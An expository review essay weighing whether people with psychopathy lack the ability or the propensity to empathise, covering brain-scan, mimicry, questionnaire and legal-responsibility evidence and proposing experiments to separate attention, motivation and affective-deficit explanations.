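Deming and colleagues gave clearer instructions. They showed 94 male prisoners pictures of two people interacting, for example one scolding or consoling the other, with a shape covering one person's face. On half the trials, the prisoner had to work out what the hidden person felt in order to choose which of two faces belonged behind the shape. On the other half, he could ignore the person's feelings because he only had to choose which of two shapes matched the one in the picture.

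Men with higher PCL-R scores did worse on scenes of fear, sadness and happiness compared with neutral scenes (correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3), but not on scenes of anger. Blair's theory predicts this pattern, since fear and sadness are signs of distress and happy faces are rewards. The task asked prisoners to judge feelings rather than share them, but the two may be connected. According to Künecke and colleagues, people partly simulate an emotion to recognise it, especially when recognition is difficult, so weak feeling could produce wrong answers.

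PCL-R scores were not related to overall accuracy on the face task relative to the shape task. Part of the shortfall on emotional scenes could come from the neutral scenes they were compared with, as can happen in a brain-scan contrast.

The scans gave the view weaker support. Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores had weaker activity only for fear. The difference appeared in the left anterior insula, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and several regions further back that aren't part of Blair's theory, but not in the amygdala. Each emotion had only 14 trials, so Deming and colleagues could easily have missed differences for sadness and happiness. They also point out that recognising fear in these pictures meant spotting a threat, such as a spider or a man with a bat. A prisoner who was slow to spot the threat would have chosen the wrong face for reasons unrelated to empathy.

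The prisoners could earn money for good performance in two of the four rounds, which could have helped to compare explanations. On the motivation view, payment should improve the high scorers' accuracy, but the main analyses combined the paid and unpaid rounds. Deming and colleagues had also planned to use the task to test four theories of psychopathy, but they dropped the plan because most of their checks suggested that the task had not created the conditions those theories required.

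*An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* (Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2022) reports another experiment from the same group, which found no deficit. In it, 88 male prisoners watched six-second videos of actors whose faces changed from neutral to angry, frightened, disgusted, sad or joyful. PCL-R scores were unrelated to how accurately the men named the emotion, how intense they thought it was, how much they sweated or how much their heart rate slowed.

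These videos were much easier than the scenes with a hidden face. The men named fear correctly 96 per cent of the time and joy 98 per cent, which leaves little room for differences between participants to show. A defender of the affective-deficit view can say that compensating works only when the answer is obvious. That would fit both experiments, but nobody varied the difficulty within one experiment to check.

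Reviews of studies on emotion recognition disagree too. Künecke and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Marsh and Blair that found antisocial people worse at recognising fear and sadness, but found no difference between those with and without psychopathy. A later meta-analysis found that people with psychopathy had trouble recognising fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in faces. If both are right, some of the trouble with fear may be common among antisocial people.

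### Frowning along with someone else

People's faces move slightly to match the faces they are looking at, usually without their noticing. Psychologists call this *facial mimicry*, and many think it is part of how people share feelings. It is useful for testing the affective-deficit view because the movements are hard to fake, like the students' smiles and frowns.

Künecke and colleagues measured activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in 261 men from German prisons, forensic hospitals and the community. The men judged whether each of 304 briefly shown faces was angry, happy, sad or neutral. The researchers expected the 80 men with high psychopathy scores to mimic happy and sad faces less than the others did, but found no significant difference for any expression. They concluded that the result conflicts with Blair's theory and suggested that people with psychopathy may be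 able to mirror others' emotions but unwilling to empathise.

This was a far larger sample than previous studies had used. One earlier study, which found less mimicry of yawns and laughs in psychopathy, compared 12 offenders with 10 other people and had a single observer judge the videos. But the new result is weaker evidence about distress than it seems. Averaged across all the men, the muscle responded no differently to sad or angry faces than to neutral ones, so only the happy faces produced any mimicry to compare. The researchers also left out fearful faces, because no facial muscle responds to them reliably. The study therefore could not test mimicry of sadness or fear, the two expressions that matter most to Blair's theory. The later experiment by Deming and colleagues measured four facial muscles, but its videos did not produce mimicry in the sample as a whole, so it can't settle the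 question.

Künecke and colleagues mention an experiment in which Eisenbarth, Alpers and Kosson told participants to frown or smile deliberately at faces and other emotional pictures. Those with stronger emotional traits of psychopathy moved the relevant muscles less. The affective-deficit view needs a gap like this, one that remains under explicit instruction, but people can frown on request without feeling anything, so the gap may concern expression more than emotion.

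### What people say about their own feelings

If people with psychopathy have weak emotions, they may also have trouble noticing and naming them, which psychologists call *alexithymia*. After a row with his brother, someone with alexithymia might say that his chest is tight but not realise that he is angry.

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) pooled 72 articles covering 15,016 people to see how psychopathy relates to alexithymia and to scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

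| Questionnaire scale | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Alexithymia, total | 0.21 |
| Difficulty describing feelings | 0.20 |
| Difficulty identifying feelings | 0.16 |
| Thinking about outside events more than inner states | 0.15 |
| Empathy, total | −0.31 |
| Empathic concern | −0.29 |
| Perspective taking | −0.22 |
| Personal distress | −0.14 |

The correlation is in the direction the affective-deficit view predicts, but alexithymia accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in psychopathy. The personal distress result fits the view less well. The scale measures how upset people become when they see others suffer, which is close to the response that Blair thinks is missing, yet it had the weakest correlation with psychopathy of the empathy scales. One possible reason is that the studies mixed different kinds of psychopathy. Burghart and Mier note that some questionnaires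 separate primary psychopathy, which goes with low anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which goes with high anxiety and antisocial behaviour. Anxious people probably get upset easily, so the two kinds could partly cancel out in the combined results.

The distinction between primary and secondary psychopathy also weakens the evidence from alexithymia. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* reports that researchers have found alexithymia more often in secondary than in primary psychopathy. If weak emotion caused both alexithymia and callousness, alexithymia should be more closely linked to primary psychopathy.

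Studies that separate the traits of psychopathy give the view clearer support. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, describes a survey by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University. They gave 300 adults, with an average age of about 20, questionnaires on three psychopathic traits and on affective empathy, cognitive empathy and empathic concern. Callous people reported much less affective empathy and less concern. Egocentric people reported only less concern, and antisocial people only less cognitive empathy. Together, the empathy scores explained 58 per cent of the variation in callousness but 8 per cent in antisociality.

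So a lack of shared feeling seems to be linked to the callous traits and not to rule-breaking. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues), a much larger meta-analysis, fits the point about rule-breaking. Antisocial groups scored 0.43 standard deviations below others on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 below on affective empathy.

The 58 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because a callousness score, like a PCL-R score, already partly reflects a lack of empathy. Goodhew and Edwards also surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether low empathy leads to callousness or the reverse.

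All of these questionnaires ask people what they tend to feel, so they measure propensity rather than ability. This limitation matters more here than the usual worry about honesty, because a man who could share his wife's grief but never bothers to would score as low as a man who couldn't. The results therefore support the claim that people with psychopathic traits feel less for others in ordinary life, which all three views accept, but they don't show why.

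Research on live conversation avoids part of this problem. Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*, reports on an experiment by Matthias Burghart and colleagues in New Zealand. Forty-one pairs of people took turns telling each other about good events, bad events and regrets while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin responses. Afterwards they watched a video of the conversation and rated, moment by moment, how strong their own emotions had been and how strong they thought their partner's had been.

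People with higher psychopathic traits judged their partner's emotions as accurately as others did. But those high in self-centred impulsivity felt emotions that matched their partner's less closely, and those high in coldheartedness tended to have skin responses less in step with their partner's. Inattention is not an obvious explanation for the mismatch, since someone who follows a story of regret accurately is presumably attending to the other person's feelings. The sample was small, however, and the researchers call the results preliminary. And the shortfall in shared emotion went with impulsivity, whereas Blair's theory would predict it mainly in coldhearted people.

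### The dispute over the amygdala and fear

Blair's theory puts the fault in the amygdala, but brain scans do not consistently show one there. Shane and Groat found no difference between groups in amygdala activity when offenders just watched unpleasant pictures. Decety and colleagues cite a small study in which people with psychopathy had a stronger right amygdala response to such pictures than controls. In their own study, participants who scored high on psychopathy had an amygdala response when they imagined themselves in pain.

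Supporters can reply that the traits of psychopathy may affect the amygdala in opposite directions. Decety and colleagues also cite a study of 200 young adults in which those with stronger interpersonal traits had a weaker amygdala response to fearful faces, while those with stronger lifestyle traits had a stronger response to angry ones. In a study that uses only total scores, these effects could cancel out. *Emotional and attentional anomalies* (2026), which measured startle, also found that results differed by trait, and people who were only disinhibited showed no anomaly of emotion or attention. This reply is reasonable only if researchers predict which trait goes with which response before they look at the data.

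Evidence on fear raises a different problem for this view. According to Deming and colleagues, Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues reassessed that evidence in 2016 and concluded that people with psychopathy have specific difficulty processing threats but do not necessarily feel less fear. A man might be slow to notice that a dog is about to bite, yet be as frightened as anyone else once he does. If so, the weakness is in detecting threats, which is closer to the attention view, and "shallow emotion" may be a poor description of the deficit.

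The affective-deficit view can be consistent with this because Blair's mechanism depends on how people respond to others' distress, not on how afraid they are for themselves. The strong response to imagining oneself in pain also supports the view. So does a survey of 2,604 adults by Raine, Chen and Waller, in which people with higher psychopathy scores had a larger shortfall in empathy for others' negative experiences than for their positive ones.

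But a claim limited to other people's distress doesn't predict the weak response of Shane and Groat's high scorers to a set of pictures that included snakes and spiders. A general emotional deficit would predict that response, but it would also predict a weak response to one's own imagined pain, and Decety and colleagues found a strong one. The narrower claim fits both experiments only if the weak response in Shane and Groat's came mainly from the pictures of suffering people, which their analysis did not separate from the rest.

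The timing of brain responses is also a difficulty for this view. If the automatic response is weak and deliberate effort makes up for it, the differences linked to psychopathy should be largest in the first fraction of a second and shrink afterwards. Künecke and colleagues describe a brain-wave study by Decety and others that found nearly the opposite. Psychopathic traits were related to the later, more deliberate responses but hardly to the early, automatic ones. This fits the motivation view, in which someone registers another person's pain but doesn't attend to it further. However, an earlier study of young offenders, which Decety and colleagues cite, did find an early difference. When those with psychopathic traits saw people being injured, they lacked a response that normally appears after about 120 milliseconds, while their brains responded more strongly than normal to the movement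 and touch in the scene.

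## Does a normal response to instruction show an ability to empathise?

On all three views, offenders with high psychopathy scores can respond more like other people when an experimenter asks them to empathise. The views differ on what this proves. For the researchers who ran the Dutch experiment, it suggests that the offenders have the ability to empathise and seldom use it. Their reasoning has four steps:

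1. When an experimenter tells people with psychopathy to empathise, their brains respond about as strongly as other people's.
2. That brain activity shows that they are empathising.
3. So they are able to empathise.
4. So what they lack is the propensity to do it unasked.

### Are the responses under instruction really equal?

These experiments were small enough to miss a real difference between the groups. The Dutch team tested 18 offenders and 26 controls, so the standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(1/18 + 1/26), or about 0.31 standard deviations, and the usual 95 per cent margin is about 0.6. Even if the team had measured the same average response in both groups, the offenders' true response could have been about 0.6 standard deviations weaker or stronger than the controls'. The margin is almost the same for Shane and Groat's 15 high scorers and 52 others.

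A gap of 0.6 standard deviations is large in this field. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.3, and Burghart and Mier's pooled correlation between psychopathy and self-reported empathic concern was −0.29. A deficit as large as the one people with psychopathy report on questionnaires could therefore have persisted undetected under instruction. Noise in the scans makes this more likely. If half of the variation in a brain measure were noise, a true gap of 0.6 would appear as about 0.4.

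To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers first choose the smallest gap that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If the groups really are equal, an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap of half a standard deviation requires about 70 people in each group. For a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, it requires about 190. None of the experiments in which the gap shrank had close to 70 people per group.

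Group averages can also hide differences between people. If 12 of 18 offenders responded at 120 per cent of the controls' level under instruction and the other six at 60 per cent, the offenders' average would equal the controls' even though a third of them had a marked deficit. Such variation is plausible because people can reach a PCL-R score of 30 with very different emotional traits.

The two groups don't have to respond equally for the argument to show some ability, though. If offenders' responses rise a good deal when someone asks them to empathise, they probably don't lack the ability entirely, even if a gap remains. Equality matters for the stronger claim that their ability is intact and the whole difference between the groups lies in propensity. The experiments are too small to support that claim, so people with psychopathy could have both a somewhat weaker ability and a much weaker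 propensity.

### Does the activity show that they are empathising?

Psychologists call the second step a *reverse inference*, which means reasoning back from activity in a brain region to the mental process that caused it. The more often the region responds to other things, the weaker the inference.

Suppose a brain region responds in 80 per cent of cases in which people share someone's pain, and in 40 per cent of cases in which they are doing something else, such as concentrating hard. (These figures are invented.) If a researcher initially thinks a participant is equally likely to be sharing the pain or not, then after seeing the region respond she should put the chance that he is sharing it at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 per cent. If the region responded in only 10 per cent of the other cases, the chance would be about 89 per cent.

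The Dutch team made their interpretation more secure by looking at regions that had responded to each participant's own experience of touch, but more than one process could still explain the activity. Chang and colleagues classify the same experiment as a test of *theory of mind*, another name for cognitive empathy. They conclude that adults with psychopathy can work out others' feelings when told to but don't do so without instruction, though they call this somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. So researchers have used the same scans as evidence both that people with psychopathy can share others' feelings and that they can work them out, though a swindler needs only the second of these abilities.

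Studies of students also show that a stronger bodily response to someone's pain does not always mean more concern for that person. In *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, male students with strong psychopathic traits had a larger response to others' pain in the brain's system for touch, but reported less empathic concern. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* cites a similar finding by Fecteau and colleagues that healthy people who scored high on a psychopathy scale had a stronger sensorimotor response to others' pain.

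This objection also weakens the evidence from passive conditions. If a strong response isn't good evidence of empathy, we need a reason to think a weak one is good evidence of its absence. A critic could reply that people need this brain activity to share a feeling, but that having it doesn't guarantee they do. A weak response would then show that someone isn't sharing much, and a normal one would leave the question open. But Lockwood concludes that people's experience of others' feelings can rely on brain responses that don't overlap with first-hand experience as well as on those that do. If so, the overlapping activity may not be necessary either.

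Effort could also produce this activity, as Shane and Groat's "decrease" trials suggested. But if effort added the same amount to everyone's signal, the gap between the offenders and the controls would not narrow. Effort explains the narrowing only if the high scorers worked harder than the others, or if the others' activity had little room to rise.

Participants may also want to please the experimenter, since the instruction makes it obvious what she hopes to see. This is a serious problem for ratings, because a man can press 3 instead of 2. It is less serious for scans, because he can raise the activity in his insula only indirectly, for example by trying to feel the actor's pain. If he succeeds in feeling it, he has shown that he can, even if he only wanted to please the experimenter. But the scan could be misleading if he did something easier that produces similar activity, such as remembering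 how he broke his own wrist.

### An ability to do what, and when?

A lifeguard locked in a changing room knows how to swim and is fit to do it, but she can't swim out to a child drowning in the pool next door. Philosophers would say she has the *general ability* to swim but not the ability to swim *in her situation*.

The instructed condition shows what participants can do in one very favourable situation. They lie in a quiet room with nothing else to do, someone tells them exactly what to attend to, and they gain nothing by hurting the person on the screen. A normal response there reasonably suggests some general ability to empathise, but it is much weaker evidence that the same person could feel for a householder who surprises him during a burglary, the kind of situation that worries other people.

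The instruction also gives participants a prompt that they might not be able to give themselves. Suppose an old man takes his pills correctly whenever his daughter phones to remind him, but forgets on days when she doesn't, although he wants to take them. His propensity to take them unprompted is low because he is unable to remember without help. On the attention view, people with psychopathy can similarly empathise once somebody has directed their attention to the other person's feelings, but may be unable to direct it there themselves while pursuing a goal of their own.

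This weakens the fourth step even if the other three hold. A low propensity to empathise can come from a lack of interest, as on the motivation view, or from an inability to get started. Experiments that only compare passive and instructed conditions cannot distinguish these explanations, because the instruction both reminds participants to empathise and gives them a reason to.

The affective-deficit view challenges the third step. If offenders reach the normal result by another route, like the colour-blind driver at the traffic lights, whether they have "the ability to empathise" depends on whether the phrase means getting that result or getting it in the usual way.

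For many purposes, it makes no difference whether empathy comes from the usual process or a substitute. If a husband works out that his wife is upset and comforts her, she may not care that it took him a few seconds of thought. But a substitute can fail where the usual process would work. If compensation explains the instructed responses, they should weaken when people have little time, are busy, or find the other person's feelings hard to work out. The atypical response that Decety and colleagues found when prisoners imagined another person's pain may be such a failure, although it may also have occurred because they were never asked to share the pain.

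A person could be fully able to share others' feelings without being able to care about them, as the passer-by who hurried away from the crying boy illustrates. The Dutch researchers asked offenders to feel what an actor felt, which they could have done perfectly without wishing him well. Only Arbuckle and Shane asked offenders to raise their concern for people in pain, and the evidence that the offenders did so was again brain activity. The evidence that people with psychopathy can care when asked is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can share a feeling.

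### Propensity and costly helping

Keysers and Gazzola (2014), in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, developed the distinction between ability and propensity from brain-scan results like those of the Dutch experiment. They argue that researchers need this distinction to describe empathy in psychiatric disorders, including psychopathy and autism. They also propose that propensity might be the best predictor of *costly helping* (helping someone at some sacrifice to oneself). They suggest how social neuroscientists could start to study the difference between ability and propensity.

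One empathy score per person is not enough, as an invented example shows. Ana scores 9 out of 10 when asked to empathise but 2 when nobody asks. Bea scores 6 when asked and 5 when not. A researcher who tests people only under instruction will rank Ana first, but if both women pass a man who has collapsed in the street, Bea is more likely to feel something for him.

Sharing someone's pain may be part of what moves people to give something up to relieve it. If so, a person's spontaneous response should affect costly helping more than the response he could produce on request, because opportunities to help usually arise with no experimenter asking him to empathise.

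This claim could be false, though one could object that it is almost true by definition, because a measure taken without prompting ought to predict unprompted behaviour. A fundraiser who asks people to imagine how cold a homeless child feels is instructing them to empathise. If people do most of their giving after such requests, their ability to empathise might predict how much they give better than their propensity does.

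Several findings are consistent with Keysers and Gazzola's proposal. *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping* reports that people who sweated more in response to another person's pain later helped more when helping required a sacrifice. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (2024), Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, including Keysers and Gazzola, studied people who report feeling pain in their own bodies when they see others in pain. Participants in a scanner watched someone, who was secretly working with the researchers, receive painful stimulation, and could give up money to reduce its intensity. In Medical Xpress' *What is the neural mechanism behind helping someone at your own cost?* (2024), Ioumpa says that the people who felt others' pain in their bodies were also more prosocial.

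People with this condition, called mirror-pain synaesthesia, presumably have a very high propensity to share pain, because they do so without being asked. But they may also have an unusually strong ability to share it, so the result does not show whether propensity or ability led them to give. They may also have paid partly to end their own discomfort.

Evidence from daily life has a different weakness. In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, people reported whether, in the past 15 minutes, they had had an opportunity to empathise, had taken it, and had done something helpful. Those who reported an opportunity were much more likely to report helping (r = 0.77), and those who empathised when they could were more likely still (r = 0.34). Nobody told them to empathise, so this comes close to measuring propensity. But the reports can't show whether empathy led to the helping, or whether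 people who had just helped someone remembered feeling more for that person.

The figure for opportunities may also be relevant to the attention view, because people can report only the opportunities they notice. Someone who never noticed that a colleague was upset would report no opportunity, so researchers who looked only at how often he took his opportunities would miss the reason he didn't help.

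Other researchers doubt that empathy drives helping at all. *Do Empathic Individuals Behave More Prosocially?* describes the question as still debated after many studies. If the link is weak in people generally, the propensity to empathise could predict helping better than the ability does and still predict it poorly.

These studies do not test Keysers and Gazzola's comparison, because they did not measure how well the same people could empathise when asked. A direct test would measure each person's response with and without instruction, then see which predicts how much he later gives up for someone else. The brain-scan experiments on psychopathy took both measurements but did not observe helping.

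Questionnaires would be an easier approach and would make large samples possible, but people may misjudge their own ability. *The validation of a Mandarin version of the Empathy Components Questionnaire* describes recent work that treats empathic ability and empathic motivation as separate components, each contributing to differences between people. Motivation is also not the same as propensity, since an old man can want to take his pills and still forget.

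### The comparison with autism

Steven Gillespie, Joseph McCleery and Lindsay Oberman replied to the Dutch study in a letter to *Brain*, the journal that had published it. According to the University of Birmingham's *Letter published in the journal Brain in reply to a study*, they concluded that in autism the activation of brain regions involved in empathy seems to depend on whether the autistic person knows the person they are watching. This might explain why autistic people can seem socially aloof. They suggested that people with psychopathy may show a complete failure of empathy, which might account for their greater tendency to use aggression as a means to an end.

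Oberman, Ramachandran and Pineda (2008) had studied familiarity in an earlier experiment, reported in *Modulation of mu suppression in children with autism spectrum disorders*. They measured the mu wave, a brain rhythm that weakens both when people move and when they see others move. They showed autistic and non-autistic children four 80-second videos: a stranger's hand grasping something, the hand of a parent, guardian or sibling doing the same, the child's own hand doing the same, and two bouncing balls. In both groups, mu waves weakened more for the familiar hand than for the stranger's, so a stronger response to familiar people is not specific to autism.

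The letter's contrast is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch results. The offenders responded nearly normally when asked to empathise, so "complete failure" can describe at most their unprompted response, which was reduced but not absent. They were also watching strangers' hands. If they turned out to respond normally to their own children's hands, the difference from autism would be even smaller.

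In their reply, Keysers and colleagues used the comparison to try to understand empathy better, both in patients and in the normal population. They noted that researchers have divided empathy in various ways, for example into a cognitive and an emotional part. Their title makes a different division, between spontaneous and deliberate vicarious representations.

Dividing empathy into understanding and sharing feelings gives a different account of the same people than dividing it into prompted and spontaneous responses. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* gives the usual account, based on the first division. Autistic people struggle to understand others' feelings but do share them, so they may hurt someone without meaning to, while people with psychopathy understand feelings but don't share them. Under the second division, the two groups may look similar, with a fairly normal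 response on request and a weaker one unprompted. That similarity is a reason to keep both divisions, since a low propensity to understand feelings and a low propensity to share them are likely to cause different kinds of harm.

Zaki's motivational account of empathy covers people generally, and in Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* he applies it to both psychopathy and autism. He criticises the assumption that some people are simply good at empathy and others are not. He thinks autistic people respond better to relatives, and when told to attend to someone's feelings, because both situations motivate them, but he adds that the improved responses are not necessarily normal. Familiarity may also help in a way unrelated to motivation, because years of practice make a parent's face easier to read.

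*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared the two groups directly. The offenders responded less than controls to every signal except the sound of crying. This exception fits poorly with the affective-deficit view, which would predict the largest gap for crying. Since the experiment had no instructed condition, it shows only that the two groups' spontaneous responses differ in degree.

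### "Can't", "won't" and blame

People usually blame someone less for what he couldn't help. They wouldn't blame a blind man for walking past an injured stranger he didn't see, but they would blame a man who saw the stranger and didn't feel like stopping. Whether people with psychopathy are unable or unwilling to empathise therefore seems to bear directly on how much blame they deserve for hurting others.

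In many legal systems, a defendant can plead insanity because he lacked either knowledge or control. Under the McNaughton rule, he is excused if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing that what he was doing was wrong. Some systems also excuse a person who could not resist an impulse. Neither defence refers to empathy, so a lack of it matters legally only if it prevents someone from understanding that an act is wrong or from resisting an impulse.

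Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), in *Psychopathy*, describe how philosophers' opinions have changed. The prevalent view used to be that people with psychopathy should not be held accountable, because they lack remorse and empathy and cannot understand or follow moral norms. They cite Neil Levy's 2007 work among the arguments for this view. Part of the evidence came from Blair's experiments in the 1990s on the difference between moral and conventional rules. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair found that people with psychopathy did not make this distinction, which suggested that they saw moral rules as no different from conventional ones.

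Later experiments by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl did not replicate this finding, and people with psychopathy may make fairly normal moral judgments. Jurjako and Malatesti argue in a separate paper that we cannot easily rule out that people with psychopathy are morally and criminally responsible, and Heidi Maibom defends a similar position. In a 2018 paper, she argues that there are no conclusive reasons to think they completely lack empathy or the emotional responses behind it. Studies find deficits in emotion and decision-making, but she thinks these rarely justify the claim that the capacity is entirely missing.

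The instruction experiments support Maibom on this point, since a response that rises on request is not missing altogether. But they don't refute Levy, because moral understanding may require more than a feeling someone can produce on request. The dispute also depends on an older disagreement about morality. Sentimentalists hold that normal moral judgment rests on emotions, so people who feel little for others may never fully grasp why hurting them is wrong. Rationalists think it rests on reasoning, so weak feeling need not excuse anyone.

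The three explanations of psychopathy have different implications for blame. The motivation view comes closest to treating the lack of empathy as unwillingness. If a man could feel for his victim and didn't because it would get in the way, his lack of empathy reflects his priorities, and courts do not excuse people for having bad priorities. However, Zaki warns against concluding that the deficits in autism and psychopathy are in some way people's own fault, since both involve differences in responses to social cues that appear early in development. The two positions are compatible, because a man who did not choose as a child to find other people's feelings unrewarding may still deserve blame for robbing someone when he knows it is wrong and could have refrained.

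On the attention view, a person with psychopathy who hurts someone resembles a driver who is reading a text message and doesn't see a cyclist. We blame the driver because he could have put the phone away. The comparison holds if people with psychopathy can deliberately widen their attention, but not if it narrows automatically however careful they try to be. Inattention also becomes a weaker excuse the longer an offence lasts. A victim who begs her attacker to stop is doing much the same as an experimenter who tells him to think about someone's feelings. If instruction works in the scanner, her pleading should work too, unless his focus on his goal keeps him from noticing it.

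The affective-deficit view seems to give people with psychopathy the best excuse for harming others, since it holds that they can't feel what others feel in the ordinary way. Some writers argue that because such people failed to learn from punishment early in life, they know the rules but cannot turn that knowledge into a reason to hold back. But a colour-blind driver who knows that the top light means stop has no excuse for running a red light. If people with psychopathy can work out that an act will hurt someone, they too have a substitute for the feeling they lack, although using it takes more effort. The extra effort may be a reason to blame them somewhat less, but it doesn't excuse them. A deficit in feeling is also different from a deficit in control, since someone who feels little when others suffer may be entirely able to stop himself from hitting them.

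Philosophers also consider emotions other than empathy relevant to responsibility. Some theories say that a person deserves blame only if he can feel certain moral emotions, so a man who can't feel guilt may not deserve blame. Erick Ramirez replies that some people with psychopathy can understand and feel shame and embarrassment, especially those with high anxiety and "successful" ones, whose better self-control may help them avoid prison. He argues that they may count as responsible even if their guilt and empathy are severely impaired.

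Brain scans like those in these experiments would be of little use to a court. A defence lawyer could show the jury the defendant's weak response when he simply watched someone in pain, and the prosecutor could show his normal response when asked to empathise. Both scans could be accurate, but neither would show what he was able to do at the time of the offence. A diagnosis of psychopathy would not help much either. Anneli Jefferson and Katrina Sifferd argue that people with the diagnosis differ too much for a court to reliably infer legal insanity from it.

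## Which tests can tell the three views apart?

All three views can explain the gap between high scorers' responses in passive and instructed conditions. A small model with invented numbers shows why measuring these two conditions can't tell the views apart, and which other measurements could.

### Two measurements and too many unknowns

Suppose a man's response to someone else's pain depends on how much of it he takes in, how strongly he reacts to what he takes in, and how much he adds on purpose:

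response = attention × emotional gain + deliberate effort

Attention runs from 0, if he notices nothing, to 1, if he takes in everything. Emotional gain is how strongly he feels about something when he notices it fully, with 1 as the ordinary value. Deliberate effort is anything he adds intentionally, for example by imagining that the injured hand is his own. In real responses, the three probably don't combine so neatly. Suppose also that high scorers respond at 0.4 when they simply watch and at 0.9 when asked to empathise, while other people respond at about 0.9 both times.

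On the attention view, high scorers have a normal gain of 1. Their attention rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because the instruction makes the other person's feelings part of the task, so their response rises from 0.4 × 1 to 0.9 × 1. On the motivation view, the numbers are the same, but attention rises because the request makes empathising worthwhile.

On the affective-deficit view, people with psychopathy have a gain of only 0.5. When they simply watch, they already attend fairly well (0.8), so their response is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When asked to empathise, they attend fully (1.0) and add 0.4 by effort, so their response is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

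Even if gain never changes and nobody makes an effort when simply watching, two measurements can't determine the four remaining unknowns: attention in each condition, gain, and effort under instruction. A better scanner or a larger sample would make the values 0.4 and 0.9 more precise but wouldn't show which view is right.

### Four conditions that would help

Researchers could make participants look at the injury without asking them to feel anything. For example, a man who sees fingers trapped in a car door might have to press a button to show which finger is caught. If he only needed to notice the injury, his response should rise to 0.9. If his gain is 0.5, it should reach only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because nothing prompts him to add effort. The motivation view also predicts 0.9 if looking closely is enough to bring on the feeling. But he might find the finger without letting himself feel the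 pain, as some people watch the needle during a blood test while thinking about something else, and then the motivation view would predict a lower response.

Researchers could also change only how much the injured person matters to the participant. He sees the same photograph with the same instructions, but learns that the man in it will be his partner in a game for money. The motivation view predicts a large rise in his response. The attention view predicts little change, unless the news makes the partner's condition part of his goal. On the affective-deficit view, full attention would raise his response only to 0.5, though he might go higher by making an effort unasked.

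A memory load would help researchers detect that effort. If he has to remember a seven-digit number while trying to empathise, he has less capacity left for imagining or reasoning about the pain. If the load removed his effort completely, his response should fall from 0.9 to 0.5 on the affective-deficit view. But everyone's response could fall, because remembering a number may also distract people or make empathy seem more trouble than it's worth. Researchers would need to check whether high scorers' responses fall more than other people's.

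Finally, researchers could check whether the response lasts once the request ends, while the man still has a reason to care about his partner. The motivation view predicts that his response will then stay high. Without such a reason, the test can't separate the views, because a drop back to 0.4 is consistent with all three.

| What the participant does | Attention view | Motivation view | Affective-deficit view |
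|---|---|---|---|
| Watches normally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tries to empathise on request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Has to look at the injury, with no request to feel | 0.9 | 0.9, or less if he can look without feeling | 0.45 |
| Watches someone who has become worth more to him | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5, or up to 0.9 with unprompted effort |
| Tries to empathise while remembering a number | 0.9 | 0.9, or less if it no longer seems worth it | 0.5 |
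| Watches normally after the request ends | 0.4 | 0.4, or 0.9 if he still has a reason to care | 0.4 |

The test that makes participants look at the injury would need only a modest sample. Suppose the original gap of 0.5 between high scorers and others equals 0.9 standard deviations, roughly the smallest gap the Dutch experiment could reliably detect. The affective-deficit view then predicts a remaining gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the attention view predicts none. With 25 to 30 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 if it existed, and about the same chance of ruling it out if it didn't. If the true gap were half as large, they would need about four times as many people.

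### Looking away on purpose

People with psychopathy may seldom empathise unasked because they generally overlook other people's feelings, or because they avoid unpleasant ones. Either explanation is compatible with their empathising when asked, so a test that only compares prompted and unprompted empathy can't separate them. Measuring unprompted responses to both joy and distress could. If they generally overlook feelings, they should respond less than other people to both, whereas if they avoid unpleasant feelings, the difference should appear mainly for distress.

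The attention and motivation views are hard to separate because people can avoid empathy by turning their attention elsewhere. Under both views, attention is 0.4 when people with high psychopathy scores simply watch.

If high scorers miss distress more than equally irrelevant things that don't upset them, avoidance is the better explanation. Riser and colleagues found something like this in a jail study, where the men's attention moved away from sad faces only after they had recalled a sad event. Response speed is a poor clue, because motives may affect responses within a fifth of a second.

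Incentives seem a more direct test, but an attention theorist can always say that a reward changed the man's goal. To get round this, researchers could pay him to notice when his partner is in distress while he does another demanding task, such as sorting letters against the clock. If the payment is large enough, the motivation view predicts that high scorers will notice as often as other people. The attention view predicts that they will still miss more, because they can't easily shift their attention from the letters.

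### Telling children to look at the eyes

Some experiments have directed participants' attention to the part of a face that shows fear. They mostly tested children with *callous-unemotional traits* (callous traits for short), who show little guilt, empathy or emotion. Many researchers regard these traits as an early form of the emotional side of psychopathy.

In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues showed faces to 65 boys aged 9 to 17 in Sydney schools. Each face appeared for two seconds, and the boys picked its emotion from a list of six. When they could look wherever they liked, boys with stronger callous traits were worse at recognising fear (a correlation of −0.36). When the researchers told them to look at the eyes, the correlation vanished (0.05), and when they told them to look at the mouth, it returned (−0.24). If the boys had only been improving with practice, they should have done best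 in the mouth condition, which came last.

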